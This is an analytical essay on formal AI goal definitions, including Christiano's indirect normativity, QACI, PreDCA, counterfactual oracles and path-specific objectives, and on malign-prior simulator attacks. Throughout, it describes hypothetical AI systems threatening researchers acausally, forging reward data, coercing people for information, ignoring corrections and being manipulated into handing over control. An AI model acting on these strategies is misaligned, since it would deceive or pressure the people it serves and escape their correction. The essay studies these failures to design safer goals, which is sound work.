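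The AI may not know which kind of researchers R contains. Let q be its probability that they will predict its policy and give in. Stubbornness earns 1 if they give in and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is q. Cooperation is worth 0.6, so the AI is stubborn only if q is above 0.6. If the researchers would return B whatever they predicted, and the AI knew this, it would cooperate. The researchers could therefore protect themselves by refusing to give in, but they would get nothing if the AI was stubborn anyway.

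Stubbornness also requires the AI to choose its policy before it learns the answer and then stick to it. An AI that reconsidered after reading "B" would see that working for B earns 0.6 and doing nothing earns 0, so it would not carry out its threat. Researchers who predicted this would ignore the threat.

The researchers may have good reasons to predict the AI, even though the table suggests they never should. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that they have worded B badly, so that the AI can satisfy the wording without helping anyone. If they return B without simulating the AI, they can expect 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. If they simulate the AI first, they can find and correct the mistake, which gives them 0.6 if the AI is cooperative but 0.1 if it is stubborn. Simulating the AI is better only if they think the chance of facing an AI that would be stubborn towards them is below 30 per cent.

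### Bargains, threats and a channel the AI ignores

The stubborn policy works as a threat, but simulated people and an AI could also make a deal. One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* described Christiano's whole proposal as acausal trade. The AI controls our world but cares only about the calculation, while the people in the calculation care about our world but can't affect it. If all goes well, the AI turns our world into a utopia and the people return a high number. *an argument against indirect normativity*, a later LessWrong discussion, instead considers the problem of acausal threats for Christiano's idea. One participant agreed that this is a weakness of the approach.

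The bargain and the threat both work only if the AI responds to predictions of what it will choose. Under Christiano's definition, designers can't remove the threat by building an AI that ignores these predictions, because the AI would then have no reason to help. With R, designers can remove the threat this way and the AI still has a reason to help. So it is safer for the researchers to return a rule that an AI can satisfy in the physical world than a number that only a prediction can change.

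Chris Olah had an idea for making an AI ignore one particular route of influence, and *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* tries to formalise it. In the post's example, an AI maximises its reward signal but ignores the effect of its actions on the source code that determines the reward. The calculation uses two actions. It works out the code as if the AI had taken an assumed action a₀, then holds that code fixed and works out the reward for the action a that the AI is considering:

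value = E[U(C)], with code m drawn from P(m | do(a₀)) and reward C drawn from P(C | do(a), do(m)).

Here "do" means setting something directly rather than observing it. An AI that rewrites its code gains nothing by this measure, because the code used in the calculation doesn't depend on a.

We could apply the same method to R by replacing the code with the goal that R returns, and the actions with the AI's policies. If we assume a cooperative policy, the calculation fixes the goal at B, where cooperation scores 0.6 and stubbornness scores 0. But if we assume a stubborn policy, researchers who predict this policy return A, and both policies score 1, so the AI would have no reason to give up its stubbornness. The method therefore depends on assuming the right policy. "Do" would also have to cover the AI's decision as it appears inside R, as well as its physical actions.

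Researchers couldn't safely search through possible futures even if the AI completely ignored predictions. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, which credits Christiano's definition with inspiring its central idea, warns that an unrestricted search will find worlds that seem irresistible to whoever inspects them but conceal terrible suffering. The search can find such a world without anyone having designed it, as long as it is among the possibilities searched.

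### Can the AI work out what the definition means?

An AI can't be guided by U or manipulate it unless the AI can form beliefs about U. Christiano hoped the AI could do any reasoning that people can do, and would therefore avoid whatever people suspect would score badly under U, such as torture. He didn't expect the AI to calculate U.

A commenter tested this hope by changing the definition. The designers supply a cryptographic hash of the neuroimaging data instead of the data itself. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition of H starts with a brute-force search that recovers the data from the hash, so U has the same value as before. People who know where the hash came from can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, but an AI with only the formal definition can't reach that conclusion unless it breaks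 the hash. So people may know things about U that the AI can't derive from U's text.

The reply was that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted both options. To use that understanding, the AI would first need a workable model of a human being, which might take more computing power than it initially had, even with the original data. It was also unclear what the AI could ask, because nobody knew how to formalise a word like "torture".

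Other readers discussed whether the AI would have to run the calculation. One pointed out that the AI only needs to reason about a program's likely output to follow the values it would return. Another thought that in practice the AI might have to run the program, and might "eat the universe" for the computing power. A third was more worried that an AI with realistic resources wouldn't manage to do anything at all.

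Christiano later said his main concern about the 2012 definition was that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about so abstract a calculation. A lesser concern was that the definition's hypothetical people live so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. He had noticed in 2012 that someone who discovered they were hypothetical might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

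In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. The report replaces the remote calculation with questions about people in futures that the AI could bring about. A person today who can't judge an outcome delegates the judgement to a future person under the AI's protection, who may delegate it again. Ideally, nobody in this chain could tell that they were hypothetical. To apply the definition, the AI has to make fairly easy predictions about people, and predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway.

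The new definition is easier for an AI to reason about, but the people it relies on are no longer isolated inside a program, so the AI's actions affect their lives. The definition is meant to avoid rewarding manipulation by decoupling their judgements from the AI's choice of actions, but this causes other difficulties. The critic who raised the concern about abstraction in 2012 pointed out that a long chain might end with people in a very improbable future, whom the AI had never needed to understand. Christiano hoped to keep everyone in the chain very similar to the people who would actually exist.

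He was less sure what to do about people's attachment to their own world. Suppose the AI fails to gather the resources it needs to protect them, and they discover this only at the end of the chain. Their verdict should lead the AI to choose a different future, but they might never exist in that future. If they call their own world good to avoid this, the AI loses its incentive to gather the resources.

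## How can the program use facts about the world that the AI cannot falsify?

A program needs some data about the world, because mathematics alone can't distinguish one town's residents from all the other people a computer could simulate. Christiano's definition has neuroimaging data from a real person's brain written into its text, and it takes no input while it runs. If a program instead reads its data while the AI is at work, the AI may be able to falsify them. With an output objective for P, the AI earns 100 points for forging the file D and 70 for improving the town.

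The proposed solutions make the goal or the score depend on something the AI's actions can't change. This may be what happened before the AI acted, or what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### A snapshot taken in advance

P's programmers could copy everything the program needs to know on 1 January and switch the AI on the next day. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example. An agent that has to maximise the reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't affect what was written, but if the instruction refers to what somebody will write in an hour's time, the agent can write the note itself.

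If the designers write the data directly into the AI's goal, the AI cannot forge them. But Leake's ideal input, the entire state of the world, wouldn't fit on any disk, so the designers may have to use a description instead, such as "the file on the clerk's disk at midnight on 31 December". The AI then has to work out from surviving copies what the file contained. It could overwrite all the copies, but this would only destroy its own evidence, as rigging R's printout would. Either way, the data have to predate the AI's influence. For example, a system that chatted with residents during its training may have shaped their survey answers before it began looking after the town.

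A snapshot doesn't show how the town is doing now, so it works better as the standard by which the AI judges the town. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) compares its own proposal with another, which is to learn a model of people's preferences, freeze it and reward the agent according to the frozen model. The AI would then gain nothing by persuading residents to enjoy traffic noise. But if the town's main employer closed in March, the frozen model might still rank low rents above jobs, and any mistake in the January survey would be permanent. The AI would also need fresh information about the town, and an objective that took this information from D would still reward forgery.

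### Asking a different question in the past

QACI, Orthogonal's main candidate for a formal goal, also relies on an event from before the AI acts, but it tries to use more information about the event than anyone recorded at the time. Suppose Marta, who helped write P, takes part. The day before the AI starts work, a computer sends her a long file of random characters, called the question. She spends the day at her desk and in the evening sends back a file of her own, called the answer. The contents of both files can be worthless, because the files only mark where text entered and left Marta's day. The AI's goal depends on what Marta would have sent back if she had received a different question.

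Leake and Persson worked out the mathematics. They start from all computable hypotheses about how the universe began and how it develops. Under each hypothesis, the definition has four steps:

1. Locate the recorded question, q, in some state of the world. A candidate location uses two programs. One splits the state into the question and everything else, and the other puts the two parts back together.
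2. Replace q with a new question, q′, of the same length, and reassemble the world so that Marta received q′ instead.
3. Follow this altered world forward and locate her answer.
4. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1.

The first replacement question might be "return a good scoring of actions". If we leave out the hypothesis about physics and some shared information about how to find data, the main formula is

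QACI(q′)(r) = Σ Loc(F(γ_q(q′)), Sign(r, q′))(γ), summed over all candidate locations γ.

Here γ_q(q′) is the world with q′ in place of q, and F gives the probabilities of the states that follow it. The letter r stands for a possible answer, and Sign(r, q′) is that answer with an attached code that depends on both the answer and the question. Loc gives each candidate location a weight. The formula assigns each possible answer the total weight of the locations where its signed version appears in the altered future.

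The signature has two purposes, though one reader of the post could see none. First, nobody knows in advance what Marta would have replied, so the formula has to try every possible text, and a clever enough decoding program can find almost any text somewhere. A signature that depends on q′ is unlikely to be found unless a machine that had received q′ computed it. Second, the signature helps if the definition replaces the wrong copy of the question. If a backup copy changes but the file on Marta's screen doesn't, her answer carries the signature for q and fails to match. Leake and Persson make the code take a lot of computation, and Loc penalises slow programs, so a decoding program that computed the signature itself should get less weight. They had no formal check that would rule out such a program.

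Marta has only a day, but her answer can be a program that asks further questions. She could pass her notes to another hypothetical Marta, who would spend a day improving them and pass them on, until one Marta was ready to commit to a scoring rule. The AI can guess where the chain would end without simulating any of these days in detail. Its goal is the score Marta would really have given, so it has a reason to guess accurately. It averages the scores over its hypotheses, or combines them by some form of bargaining, and picks a single action, which may be to run the AI again with new inputs.

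Forging D in June doesn't change what Marta would have written the day before the AI started. The forgery is useless if her rule judges actions by how they affect the residents, but it still earns 100 points if she carelessly writes that the best action is whichever makes P print the highest number. QACI protects her choice of a standard, but she has to choose one that a false file can't satisfy. She may also predict the AI while thinking, which would expose her to the same acausal threats as R's researchers.

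### Finding Marta's desk

The definition contains the characters of q and two large records, one made before the question existed and one made after it but before the AI's launch. Because the definition can't point directly at Marta's computer, it has to use these to identify the right place in the right universe. Loc gives a location more weight if its two programs are simple and fast, and if the altered world shares most of its past with the real one. Without the condition about the past, the altered world might contain a different Marta.

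An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, lists several ways the search could fail. Most decoding programs that find q in the real world would extract garbage from an altered world. Suppose the correct location has a weight of 2^−200 and each of 2^40 faulty locations has a weight of 2^−230. Together the faulty ones weigh 2^−190, or 1,024 times as much as the correct one, so the AI would mostly follow garbage. Arbitrary details of how computations are encoded could also dominate the scores. The post suggests asking the user to compare each pair of actions twice, in both orders, and counting only the judgements that agree.

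The AI, or a later intelligence with a copy of q, could also create false Martas by building a great many computers that receive this file and return whatever answer suits it. If the definition accepted these as instances of the question, they might outweigh the real one, much like filling in the town's survey a thousand times. The post proposes favouring locations that could have affected the AI's creation. In Leake and Persson's later version, each decoding program counts only the matching states with the most weight, which they intend to be the closest in time. The second record also has to come after the question. An attacker might still exploit the preference for simple hypotheses.

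The two records become outdated, as any snapshot does. Leake and Persson consider filling in each entry only when the AI consults it, using code that could fetch data from the internet. Nobody would have to download everything in advance, and the AI would still treat the records as fixed. But if the AI's first action was to change the town and then run itself again, the second run might fetch a version of D that the first run had forged.

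### The agent that was there before the AI

Kosoy has proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a scheme that doesn't need a recorded file. The AI works out which agent existed before it and helps that agent get what it wanted. Kosoy later renamed the scheme physicalist superimitation, and then computational superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing another agent's goals much better than that agent could. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her overview of this research, describes the scheme as still informal.

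PreDCA uses infra-Bayesian physicalism to form beliefs about which programs the universe runs, and it treats people as programs of this kind. The AI then has to decide which programs are agents. In an early version, a program G is good at pursuing a utility function U to the degree

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as G does).

If only one random policy in 1,024 would shorten the town's waiting times as much as Marta does, she scores 10 bits for this goal. The AI then subtracts the length of the goal's shortest description. If that is 6 bits, 4 remain. The subtraction stops a stone from counting as an agent just because it is perfect at behaving exactly like that stone, since that goal would take too long to describe. The subtraction may not work as well for people. Marta takes so many actions over a lifetime that "behave exactly as this brain would" could be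 shorter than a list of them. The AI might then conclude that this is her goal, although it doesn't describe what she wants for the town.

A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Marta is one because she could have left the AI switched off, but so are a cat that could have chewed through the power cable and any distant aliens who could have invaded Earth. To pick out the user from among the precursors, Kosoy suggests that the AI start up in a room with its user. The user sees everything the AI outputs, and the AI sees much of what the user does, so they affect each other more quickly and directly than any other pair of agents. The room must not contain another agent, and the designers would have to set the threshold for what counts as an agent carefully. The AI discards any hypothesis about the world in which it finds no user or more than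 one.

The AI serves only the goals Marta had before it began to influence them, so it has no incentive to change her mind. It can still consider what she would have done in situations she never faced, because it models her as a program rather than a list of past actions. There is no reward signal or survey between them that the AI could seize. If Marta wanted the residents to live well, forging D doesn't help the AI, because D isn't part of what she wanted.

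The AI does have to learn about her past from surviving evidence such as letters, photographs and purchases. It has no reason to destroy this evidence, but other people might destroy or fake some of it. When one reader raised this problem, the reply was that past events leave so many physical traces that a capable enough AI should notice the deception. The reader asked whether anyone could bound how much evidence would survive, and nobody did.

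*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* questions whether the AI would find the right programs. Suppose one program tries to prove that a formal system is consistent, while another tries to derive a contradiction from it. Their results are linked, so even if only the first is running, the world would look different if the second had a different result. Kosoy's test detects which programs' results the universe has information about, which isn't quite the same as which programs it runs. By this reasoning, the AI might detect an agent that somebody had only predicted. The critique also questions whether a model of human thinking would be precise enough to exclude impostors. It warns that even a user who wanted to leave decisions to future generations would permanently influence them, because the AI would infer the user's goals from messy behaviour that reflects the biases of the time.

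### Learning a goal without steering it

The people who wrote P may prefer to teach the AI what they want while it works. Armstrong and colleagues examine how this can go wrong, using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child would find it easier to succeed as a banker, for a reward of 10, than as a doctor, for a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Such a process is *riggable*, meaning that the learner's actions affect which goal it should expect to end up with. Even if asking the mother lowered the reward by 1 for both careers, the child would still ask her, because it would get 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor.

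A process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does changes the expected reward function. An unriggable process can still be manipulated in some ways. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

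Uninfluenceable learning rules this out by making the goal depend only on facts about the environment. If h is the agent's history of actions and observations, and μ is a possible environment, the probability that R is the right reward function has to take the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change what that environment implies about the goal. For example, if a child's parents are certain to agree, the child learns the same fact by asking either of them.

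We can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as what the agent would have learned by following a fixed policy. In the envelope example, the goal becomes the reward that somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the real one would have contained.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid. Money lies just above the agent and a stethoscope just below it. The father is one square away, the mother is two squares away, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by going straight to the mother, and the researchers treat her answer as correct.

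| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its average reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it can predict her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer, and does as he says | 2.45 | 5.0 |

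In the second case, the standard agent can predict that both parents would say "doctor". As long as it doesn't ask, its learning process gives each career a probability of one half, so it expects the money to be worth 5 points.

### The search for more information

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of building such an agent. One is the direct learning agent, which maximises the reward function its users intend. It can't observe this function, so it treats whatever the users tell it as evidence. Their fourth claim is that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for this evidence is to make it more informative about the intended function. This claim rests on the same three assumptions as the claim about change-aware agents, applied to the evidence instead of the reward function.

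A counterfactual reward agent maximises the reward function that would have been in place if it had followed a fixed safe policy. According to the paper's fifth claim, under similar assumptions, the agent's only instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent can predict that the user would then have corrected the settings, so it collects diamonds even if nobody has corrected them yet.

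An AI of either kind would gain nothing by forging survey answers to make the authors' goal easier, because it would know that it wrote them and would learn nothing from them about what the residents want. But it might still do harm to get real information. Suppose it doesn't know whether P's authors put clinics or clean air first, and finding out would raise the town's expected score from 60 to 70. Polite questions that settle the matter half the time are worth 5 points, and an interrogation that always settles it is worth 10. The AI would choose the interrogation unless it lowered the score by more than 5 points under the goals the AI considers possible. If those goals are only formulas about rents, air and waiting times, the interrogation wouldn't lower the score at all. Everitt and colleagues give forceful interrogation as an example of this danger. Neither claim rules it out, since both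 allow the agent to seek information.

Direct learning also depends on a rule for interpreting evidence, which states how likely users are to say each thing given what they intend. The agent can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes the intended function, so the designers have to supply the rule. If they assume that every survey answer comes from an honest resident, a batch of forged answers could mislead the agent, whoever forged them. The counterfactual approach avoids this problem because the agent can study how people actually update the reward function. But the agent then has to predict what people would have done in a world that never existed, which works only if they would respond the same way there as in the actual world.

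### An oracle that nobody reads

Counterfactuals can also protect a score. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, but its answers may still change the world. If the town asks how long hospital waits will be in December, an oracle rewarded for accuracy might predict very long waits. Patients would then rush to book appointments, which would make the prediction come true.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, prevent this by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, with a small probability, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real figure F and scores the answer o automatically. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. If E is the event that the answer stays hidden, the reward is

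R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates, such as −(F − o)². The oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees its answer.

In their experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw the prediction, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. A public prediction of 10.5 would have been exactly right, but the network had no incentive to make it. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions but stayed above zero when people did. This kind of error can be welcome, because people who ask about future dangers hope to prevent them.

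An oracle that can act only through its answers gains nothing from a false town file. It might persuade a clerk to alter D, but if the clerk has read the answer, the oracle has already received a score of zero. The protection fails if the oracle can reach the automatic scoring system or edit the file that the system consults in December. It also fails if the town responds to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The town can't use the oracle to learn whether a treatment works unless somebody would test the treatment even if the answer stayed hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers disappear only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers.

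### Cutting one path out of the score

An AI that runs the town has to influence it, so its designers can't score the AI as though it had done nothing. Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective, which counts the effects of an action along some causal paths and ignores those along others. They divide the world into a robust part, S, which the agent may use as it likes, and a *delicate* part, Z, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. To value an action a, the agent calculates

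U(S_a, Z_ā).

S_a is how the robust part develops after action a, and Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed after a default action ā. The agent's effect on Z doesn't count, so the agent has no incentive to control Z. This extends the earlier idea of ignoring one channel of influence to decisions made over many steps.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent plans as though the person will stay where they are, and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

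For the town's AI, the delicate part should be the way the clerk turns conditions in the town into entries in D, rather than the whole of D. P then scores the file that an undisturbed clerk would have produced from the town as the AI leaves it. Improving the town is still worth 70, but forging D is worth only 40. If the designers chose the whole of D, the score would depend on the file as it would have been under the default action. Neither forgery nor honest improvements would then count, because both reach the score through D.

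The designers have to calculate what the undisturbed clerk would have written. The most principled method is to simulate the whole town under a trusted policy. If they can't, they could use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or assume that it stays as it is. They need a simulation or further assumptions because no experiment can measure these path-specific effects, except those within a single time step.

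Removing the incentive doesn't prevent accidents. Farquhar and colleagues say that the delicate part must also be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They tested this with simulated systems that recommend articles and earn a reward for each click. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy, but preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Similarly, the town's AI could give the clerk so much paperwork that D filled up with mistakes, even if it had no interest in causing them.

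### When P's authors find a mistake

Suppose that in spring the AI puts up its row of clinics without doctors, and in June P's authors notice and correct the formula. They are reacting to what the AI did, but nobody has manipulated them.

An AI whose goal uses a January snapshot of P keeps building. An AI guided by QACI considers what Marta would have written the day before it started, so it ignores the June discovery unless she would have foreseen the problem. She could tell the AI in her answer to obey all later corrections, but this would give it a reason to influence them. An AI using PreDCA can treat the correction as evidence of what Marta wanted all along, but if she has really changed her mind, it keeps serving her earlier goals.

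The counterfactual reward agent may ignore the correction for a different reason. Its safe policy wouldn't have built any clinics, so nobody would have found the mistake. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback, and add that a direct learning agent may dismiss a valid correction if its rule for interpreting evidence is wrong. With a path-specific objective, the AI works to the corrected formula from June onwards if the designers treat the scoring formula as delicate and assume at each step that it will stay as it is, but the AI never had a reason to help them find the mistake.

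Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as asking a parent. Kosoy accepts this kind of commitment. She doubts that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is a natural enough concept to formalise, and would rather get the user's goals right from the start. This seems to me to demand a lot of a method that might misidentify the user, for example by mistaking a cat for them.

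Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI learns its goal by an uninfluenceable process but is change-blind about that process. If the learning goes wrong, P's authors can replace the process with a rule that always returns their latest version of P. The AI would have no reason to stop them, but also no reason to stop anyone else who gained access to the process.

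## Can a sealed program go wrong from the inside?

Insulation keeps the AI from changing what the program computes, but it doesn't make the program safe. If the designers have sealed something dangerous into the program, the AI will run that faithfully too, and the seal makes it harder for anyone outside to intervene. Little can go wrong inside P, which only does arithmetic on a file, but much more can go wrong inside W (the simulated town) and R (the simulated researchers who write a rule for judging towns).

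### What Leake would put inside

Leake followed her 2022 proposal with a list of parts for building a goal-program. The most important parts are minds. "Ems" are uploaded people, who could judge how good a situation is or do alignment research inside the program. "Elves" are neural networks, or patchworks of software containing them, that roughly imitate human values or skills. Leake would fall back on elves if nobody could scan a brain in time, or if running uploaded people carried a greater risk of terrible suffering.

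These minds need a shared environment to work in, such as a programming system or a virtual world, and software that can support a good life for its inhabitants, perhaps forever. Program searches check possible programs for a world, model or tool that meets some criterion. Observer programs let an em or elf examine part of a simulated world and perhaps edit it. For facts about the real world, Leake suggests including a copy of as much of the internet as possible. She also suggests a simulation of Earth, if one is ever feasible, from which the program could extract researchers without scanning anyone's brain.

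Engineers could test many of these parts separately before combining them, which Leake counts as an advantage over building the outer AI. Testing works well for a programming environment, but it would reveal less about a fault that appears only after a thousand simulated years.

In her simplest design, which resembles R, simulated researchers get as much time as they need to solve alignment. They could quarrel, go mad or agree on a bad answer, and nobody outside could correct them.

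In another design, elves use the copy of the internet to reconstruct human minds, which then do the research. But the internet mostly records what people wrote, and different minds could have written the same things. If Marta's emails fit both the real Marta and somebody who writes like her but doesn't care about the town, the elves, which are themselves only rough models of human judgement, may choose the wrong one.

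In a third design, elves forever evaluate worlds that a search produces and keep only those that seem good. Leake calls this design potentially quite vulnerable to "demons", programs that pursue their own goals inside a system meant to find something else. She would also consider adding ems or elves one level above any of these designs, with the power to abort or change the plan.

### What a search can bring back

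If a search selects worlds that look good to the elves, a world whose inhabitants know about the elves and want to impress them may do very well. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that we have little idea when a search will produce an optimiser with its own aims, and lack the formal tools to find out.

Even ordinary mistakes would cause trouble at this scale. Suppose the search produces 10^12 worlds, of which one in a billion is good, and the elves recognise every good world but wrongly approve one bad world in a million. They keep 1,000 good worlds and about a million bad ones, so only about 0.1 per cent of the worlds they keep are good.

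A second layer of observers with the same error rate would reduce the million bad worlds to about one if its mistakes were independent of the first layer's. If both layers use the same neural network, whatever fooled the first will probably fool the second, and all million will remain. Independence is particularly hard to get when the inhabitants of a world are trying to fool every observer.

Leake says that a search must either fully sanitise whatever it uses or skip demonic programs altogether. Sanitising works when the goal-program can check an answer without trusting its source. If a search returns two factors of a large number, the goal-program can multiply them to check the answer and discard everything else. It can't check "a world worth living in" this way, because the test is the elves' own opinion. To skip demonic programs, the search would have to recognise them, and no general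 procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will eventually do. Designers could admit only programs that they can prove harmless, but they would probably lose most of the interesting ones.

Observers who spot a disaster also need a way to respond. By then the outer AI may have turned the Earth into computing hardware, so they can't count on handing control back to people outside. The designers have to write a fallback into the program itself, such as restoring the last state that every observer approved. The outer AI would run the fallback faithfully, just as it would have kept running the program through the disaster.

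### An unsafe AI built by the residents

A goal-program without searches could still produce a hostile optimiser if its inhabitants built one. Kosoy, who thinks the designers could put a utopia directly into the goal-program, warned that they would have to prevent its inhabitants from creating an unaligned AI that "eats the utopia". She thought this sounded achievable, assuming anyone could construct such a program.

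Suppose W's residents build an AI after 300 simulated years, and that AI takes over their town. Every step still follows from W's code, so the outer AI is achieving its goal perfectly. The outer AI would even protect the computers from anyone who tried to end the run.

Unlike real governments, W's designers can write a limit on computing into the town's laws of nature. The limit would have to apply to the town as a whole, because a million small machines can do the work of a large one. This might suit people who only want to live there, but it suits R badly, because R's researchers are supposed to study powerful AI. A computer that can simulate anything can run an unsafe AI, so the researchers would need rules about which programs they may run and observers to enforce them, which brings back the problem of observers who make the same mistakes.

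### Agents inside a hypothesis

The outer AI does its own search whenever it looks for an explanation of what it sees. In 2016 Christiano argued that an idealised version of this search is "malign", meaning that agents inside the hypotheses could manipulate whoever relies on those hypotheses.

The idealised search uses the universal prior, a probability distribution over all computable hypotheses. In its simplest form, a program L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, and the probability of a series of observations is the total weight of the programs that print it. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. If an honest and a hostile program have predicted everything so far equally well, the hostile one gets 99.9 per cent of their combined weight if it is 10 bits shorter, and 0.1 per cent if it is 10 bits longer.

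The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so the shortest program may compute its output in a roundabout way. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates this with a version of Python in which programmers must type every character of a command ten times. The easiest way to write a long program is to write one short command this way that runs the rest as ordinary Python. The rest of the program then loses any safety features of the modified language. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a certain person will type might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types.

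The inhabitants could have a reason to do this. If they work out that their universe has simple laws, they know that programs simulating it carry a lot of weight in the universal prior. They find an easily described part of their world that such a program might take its output from, and use it to send accurate predictions about our world. When somebody here is about to make an important decision, the inhabitants send a false prediction that serves their own ends. They come up with this deception themselves, so the program doesn't have to be longer to include it.

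Xu estimates how many bytes it would take to specify such a universe, using the *Game of Life*, a simple cellular automaton. The rules take a few bytes, a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life takes about 8, and an instruction for reading the output takes about 2. Xu's total is perhaps 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000.

The honest program doesn't need these extra bits, but it has to single out one sensor among all the places in our universe. The hostile program can do this with fewer bits, because its inhabitants care only about sensors that influence decisions worth manipulating. If one place in a quadrillion has a sensor that guides anybody's decisions, considering only those places saves about 50 bits. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves another 10. The inhabitants can also concentrate on users whose version of the universal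 prior gives a short description of the inhabitants' own universe. Xu estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion users fit this description, which saves another 20 to 30 bits.

The total saving is 80 to 90 bits. If describing the universe takes 10 bytes, or 80 bits, the hostile program has between one and about a thousand times the weight of the honest one. If it takes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, the hostile program is at least 38 bits longer than the honest one and has less than one part in 200 billion of its weight. A difference of six bytes therefore determines whether the attack dominates the AI's predictions or is negligible, and nobody knows any of these quantities to within six bytes.

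### The AI that concludes it is in a simulation

Kosoy thinks the hostile program may save far more, because of what she calls bridge rules. An AI that describes the world from its own point of view needs a hypothesis that includes both the laws of physics and rules for translating quantum fields into the pixels of its camera. These bridge rules are extremely complicated. Simulators can write the AI's observations into something much easier to describe, such as their equivalent of electron spins. Kosoy told Filan that if this saves 100 bits, the simulation becomes 2^100 (about 10^30) times more likely, and the AI is practically certain that it is in one.

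In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy tells this as a story. Seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence, the Holy One, to repair a hole in their universe. The Holy One soon understands the hole but wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea. It finds no answer in physics, but being in a simulation would explain it, because simulators who wanted to influence the Holy One would simulate the world from its point of view. It concludes that the simulators really summoned it, works out roughly what they want, and prepares to serve them.

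The simulators then control what the AI expects. They might make it predict something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program they designed, and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI will reject the simulation hypothesis once it sees that the prediction was false, but by then it will have replaced itself. Filan added that the simulators could threaten the AI with terrible consequences if it ever deviates from a fixed course of action. If it never deviates, it never discovers that the threat was empty. An AI that only makes forecasts isn't safe either, since a false forecast can lead people to do something irreversible.

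This is an acausal attack, since it works only through the AI's reasoning about what the simulators would do. R's researchers face a similar danger when they predict the outer AI, but this attack can target the outer AI itself.

### How the attack reaches an untouched program

Suppose R would take a century to run, but the AI has to decide this year what to do for the town. It estimates R's rule by using a general-purpose predictor to predict what R's machine will eventually print. The honest hypothesis predicts that the rule will probably put clinics first. A hostile hypothesis with 99.9 per cent of the weight predicts that the rule will give 100 points for handing the town to a certain new AI and nothing for anything else. The handover has an expected score of at least 99.9, and building clinics can't be worth more than 0.1, so the AI hands over the town, even though R's text is intact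 and R would still have returned "clinics first".

An AI whose goal refers to R's result, not the printout, is partly protected from simulators, because they can falsify only the printout. But an AI that can't finish the calculation has to guess the result, and its methods of guessing may have the same weakness. A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) points out that logical reasoning can also be malign, because it may involve working out what hostile agents would do and what persuasive arguments they would construct.

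An AI with the goal of running a program W is also vulnerable to manipulation by simulators. If the AI can run W for 10^24 steps on Earth's resources, simulators might lead it to expect 10^40 steps in their universe in return for its obedience. The AI would be mistaken about how to get W run, even though it would know exactly what W is.

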